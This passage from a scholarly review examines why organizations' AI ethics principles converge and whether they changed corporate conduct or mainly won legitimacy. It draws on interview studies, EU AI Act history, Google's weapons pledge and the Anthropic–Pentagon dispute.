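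If shared problems made the principles alike, each organization's principles should reflect the risks of its own systems. A maker of factory robots would emphasize physical safety, a lender would emphasize discrimination, and organizations with similar systems would publish similar principles even if they had no contact. Isomorphism predicts that organizations in the same field will publish similar lists even if their systems differ, and that these lists will share incidental wording and omissions. The surge of newsroom policies in 2023 is consistent with both explanations, because ChatGPT gave every publisher the same problem at once and also a reason to look at what others were doing.

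Omissions are more informative. Only five of the 52 newsroom policies mentioned dependence on technology companies, and none discussed the environmental costs of AI. Publishers do depend on those companies, so policies written only in response to the problems they face would mention it. Copying could explain the omission, but so could reluctance to discuss an awkward subject. The most direct test would be to compare each issuer's principles with the risks of its own products, but nobody appears to have done this.

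Another possibility is that the drafters drew on an older moral tradition. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls compared six documents that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as high-profile and expert-driven. They concluded that the content fitted five principles. Four are the standard principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, is new and combines being able to understand a system with knowing who is responsible for it.

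If the documents drew their principles from bioethics, all four bioethics principles should be common, even in documents whose drafters did not know of each other, and especially where the drafters had studied ethics or medicine. The 2019 counts support this only in part. Justice and non-maleficence were among the most frequent principles, but beneficence and autonomy each appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Transparency, the most frequent, is not one of the four. The fit may also look better than it is, because Jobin and colleagues used the ethics literature to name and sort their categories.

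A moral tradition reaches committees and companies through people, which can be a form of normative isomorphism. Floridi had set out the five principles with other colleagues in 2018 and also belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines, which name explicability as one of four principles. The word is unusual, so its appearance in both texts is good evidence that they are connected. A shared moral source would rival isomorphism as an explanation only if drafters without common training, colleagues or models still arrived at the same list.

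### Do organizations only respond to pressure?

A different objection is that the theory makes organizations too passive. McGee accepted that regulation had helped make British financial firms alike, but thought institutional theory was only a partial explanation because it neglects how differently organizations respond to their circumstances. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on AI startups, uses a scale of responses from acquiescence, through compromise, avoidance and open defiance, to manipulation, in which an organization tries to control the pressure itself. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, assume that employees can also act on their own initiative, and treat corporate ethics staff as entrepreneurs who try to change their companies from within.

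The objection matters most for the large technology companies. Jobin and colleagues noted that those who issue guidelines have a strong interest in shaping AI ethics to suit their priorities, and if Hagendorff is right, companies wrote principles partly to influence what legislators would demand. Similarity between a company's principles and a government's could then be evidence that the company had exerted influence, as Meyer and Rowan's car manufacturers did, rather than responded to pressure. The order of publication would help to distinguish the two, but drafts, consultation responses and committee memberships would be better evidence, because a company can influence a government text long before either publishes anything.

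## Did the principles change conduct or mainly win legitimacy?

A company can help write a government's principles, or copy another company's, and ignore them in its own work. If companies published principles mainly to win legitimacy, their practice should fall short of what they published, they should drop commitments that become expensive, and they should stop agreeing with regulators once rules become binding. If the principles changed conduct, they should sometimes have stopped a company from doing something profitable. Following a principle isn't evidence that it had an effect if the company would have acted the same way anyway.

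Principles can both change an organization's conduct and win it legitimacy. The people who publish a statement and those who release products often work in different departments with different targets, which makes it easy to decouple practice from principles. A company may follow the easy principles and neglect the demanding ones, or follow all of them for some years and then stop. Staff hired partly for show can also start to change the company, as DiMaggio and Powell observed of specialists in other fields.

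### When rules became binding

*Talking Past Each Other?* (Evers, 2024) compares what the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. It uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts name things, argue for them and reflect their writers' position. It examines separately whether the three organizations used the same words and whether they meant the same things by them.

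From 2018, while the rules were voluntary, the Commission, Google and Microsoft used closely matching wording. All three named safety, privacy, accountability and fairness. Google had no separate transparency principle but covered it under accountability. The meanings seemed to match as well, partly because the companies wrote so little. On transparency, the Commission wanted developers to document their data and algorithms, explain their business models, and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. Microsoft wrote that people should be able to understand how AI systems behave, and that operators should be open about how and why they use them. Readers could not tell whether Microsoft accepted the Commission's more demanding version. But the Commission already treated voluntary guidance as a step towards law, while both companies considered it sufficient.

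The disagreement became public after the Commission announced in a 2020 White Paper that it intended to legislate, and continued after the AI Act proposal of April 2021. The Commission, Google and Microsoft all wanted stricter rules for riskier AI. But the Commission wanted one law for every sector, with detailed instructions on how to develop AI, while the companies preferred separate rules for each sector that would set targets and let them choose the methods. The proposal gave authorities a right to see training data and source code, and Google and Microsoft objected for reasons including security, data protection and trade secrets. The proposal also required datasets to be "free of errors and complete", which Google called technically infeasible. Microsoft added that nobody can guarantee that an AI system is fair.

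The timing fits the legitimacy reading, but a company that objects to a legal requirement may still have meant its principle. It could sincerely want fair systems and still think error-free data impossible. Legislators accepted part of that argument, since the final Act requires such data only "to the best extent possible". There is also a theoretical reason to expect such objections. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* takes its scale of responses from the organization theorist Christine Oliver, who expected organizations to resist legal coercion more than norms they adopt voluntarily.

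Evers studied only two companies, chose and coded the passages alone, and could not separate the effect of the proposed law from that of other changes in those years. Some of the new disagreement may also come from a difference in the type of document. Many of the earlier documents are principles and blog posts, which companies write to present themselves well, while the main later ones are replies to public consultations, which are meant to collect objections.

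### What ethics staff could change

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and online seminars. They concluded that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled.

The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but the way the companies organized their work created obstacles. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when fixing a serious problem could mean missing the launch date. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or user numbers, and ethics staff could rarely quantify the harm they had prevented. One former intern had to look for evidence that leaving a product unchanged would cost the company more than slowing it down, and could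 not recall anyone finding any. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

Few ethics staff could order a change, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided words like "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

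Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in 2023 and found more formal procedures at some of the companies. Before a release, product teams there had to assess risks and submit documents, and reviewers could require essential changes. At least one of these procedures began as voluntary and became compulsory once senior managers supported it.

Even so, ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurement seldom interfered with a product team's goals, while a fix could delay a launch or remove a feature. One ethics team had its fairness metric built into its company's system for testing product changes, but could not make anyone act on the results. Another wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team kept the feature because it wanted to sell it, but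 accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Legal risk was the most effective argument ethics staff had. One participant said a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff also succeeded when they presented a problem as one of product quality, or when a public scandal gave them temporary authority. A manager working on fairness saw "virtually no way" to get the work done when there was no legal risk in the short or medium term and the work conflicted strongly with product goals. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics".

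Products did change, which is some evidence that the principles affected conduct. But most of the changes came where ethics coincided with the law, product quality or the company's reputation, so companies might have made them even without the principles. Both studies also rely mainly on ethics staff, who had a limited view of product teams' decisions. Many people declined to speak to Ali and colleagues, some because of confidentiality agreements. Neither study compared companies that had principles with similar companies that had none, so neither can show how much the principles contributed.

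An experiment that Hagendorff describes did include such a comparison, though for individuals. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven scenarios that called for an ethical decision. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the others in any scenario. But the code was not an employer's AI policy, and showing people a text once is a weak test of rules that a company might enforce. Few published policies provide for enforcement, though, and only four of the 52 newsroom policies did.

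*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) attributes the gap between written principles and practice largely to competition. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public material, including company policies, executives' statements and news reports. The comparison covered each company's ethics structures, their influence on decisions, the strength of competitive pressure, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what happened to oversight as a result. All four companies kept their public commitments, but their ethics structures often had only an advisory role, and the rush to release products left less time for review. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression", meaning that oversight exists formally but has little effect on decisions inside the company. Ethics washing, by contrast, concerns the image a company presents to outsiders.

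The design cannot show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already been in public disputes over AI, so the study has no company under less pressure for comparison. One person did all the coding, without interviews or internal records. Frimpong found little visible conflict at Microsoft and took the case as a sign that even well-developed oversight is at risk, but it could equally suggest that the oversight was working.

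### Commitments that cost money

Google's principles allow a better test of whether principles constrain a company because they included specific promises. In the spring of 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and at the start of June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Google published its principles about a week later. They ruled out some applications, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but expressly allowed other military work.

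Google decided to leave Maven before it published the principles, so the principles cannot explain that decision. The protest better explains both the decision and the principles. Hagendorff cites the withdrawal as an example of a technology company departing from purely commercial behaviour, but adds that a damaged reputation is also an economic loss.

Google's withdrawal that October from bidding for the $10 billion Pentagon contract is stronger evidence, because the principles were by then in force. But Google also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The principles may have been only one reason for withdrawing, and Google gave up only a chance of winning the contract.

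In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including the weapons pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that companies and countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles still referred to international law and human rights but no longer ruled out weapons. The pledge had lasted more than six years and probably influenced at least one large bid, so it was not entirely empty. But Google could withdraw it without anyone else's consent, and did so when military demand for AI was growing.

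Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept its limits on military use, and the Pentagon penalized it for doing so. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and, for Pentagon work, by its contractors.

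Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) suggested that the full court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

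Anthropic's refusal shows that a company's stated limits can constrain it even when keeping to them does the company real harm. But the refusal is not evidence about the principles of 2016 to 2020. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its two limits are conditions on how one customer may use its models, which are much narrower than a general commitment to fairness or transparency. A refusal that harms the company can also win legitimacy with other audiences, such as employees and civilian customers, so even this case does not fully show whether principles change conduct or mainly win legitimacy.

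### Ethics washing and the replies to it

Critics who doubt the principles had much substance often accuse companies of ethics washing. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) define this as signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. They leave intentions out of the definition because outsiders can observe only conduct. A company with sincere ethics staff can therefore still be ethics washing, while a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not.

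Biddle and colleagues' main example is the external advisory council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help apply its principles. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after people inside and outside the company criticized its membership. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their recommendations. Biddle and colleagues attribute this lack of power to the council's place in the organization rather than to its members.

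They propose a test of whether an ethics office has power. The office must help the organization cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and be central enough that other departments would feel its loss. Many teams in the interview studies would probably do badly on this test. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off, which suggests that their companies expected to manage without them.

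The strongest version of the charge applies even to companies that follow their own guidelines. Hagendorff argues that ethics has almost no means of enforcing its demands, and that companies like it partly for this reason. If their guidelines persuade legislators that no law is necessary, the guidelines do harm because other companies remain free to do as they please. Hagendorff also noticed that accountability, privacy and fairness, the most common values in his review, are among those that engineers can most easily turn into technical fixes. A company can adopt such fixes without changing how it makes money. Evers gives this argument some support, having found that Google preferred flexible self-regulation to "static" law and that both companies treated fairness mainly as a technical problem.

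In Europe, however, guidelines did not prevent legislation. The Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the White Paper a year later presented such guidance as preparation for binding rules. Some of the guidelines' content then went into the AI Act proposal. The guidelines had recommended that developers document their data and algorithms so others could trace how a system reached a decision, and the proposal gave authorities the power to inspect them. The preamble to the final Act lists the seven requirements from the guidelines.

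The proposal did not adopt everything in the guidelines. It concentrated on flaws in datasets, whereas the guidelines had treated unfairness as partly a matter of human bias and institutions. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so the guidelines have so far changed the law more clearly than conduct. The European case also does not refute Hagendorff's argument about companies, because the guidelines that fed into the law were the Commission's own. Corporate principles may still have delayed or weakened the legislation, but nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them.

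Principles may also have given employees leverage, since staff can hold managers to a published promise. Google's decision in October 2018 is consistent with this. In the interviews, though, ethics staff relied more on personal relationships and legal requirements than on the published text, and some felt they were risking their careers when they objected to a product. Ali and colleagues still consider ethics washing too simple an explanation, because these employees did bring about changes, though inconsistently. Some of their jobs might not have existed without the public commitments, but neither interview study tested this.

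Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, also reject the claim that AI ethics can lead only to ethics washing. They concede that the many non-binding codes seem not to have improved practice in AI organizations. They would redesign how organizations make decisions, rather than concentrate on instilling principles in individual developers, and would back the new procedures with binding law. They think law would give companies a motive to comply and help settle what the principles mean. Interviews by Ali and colleagues show why settling the meaning matters in practice. When one ethics worker recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often no legal standard existed to settle the question.
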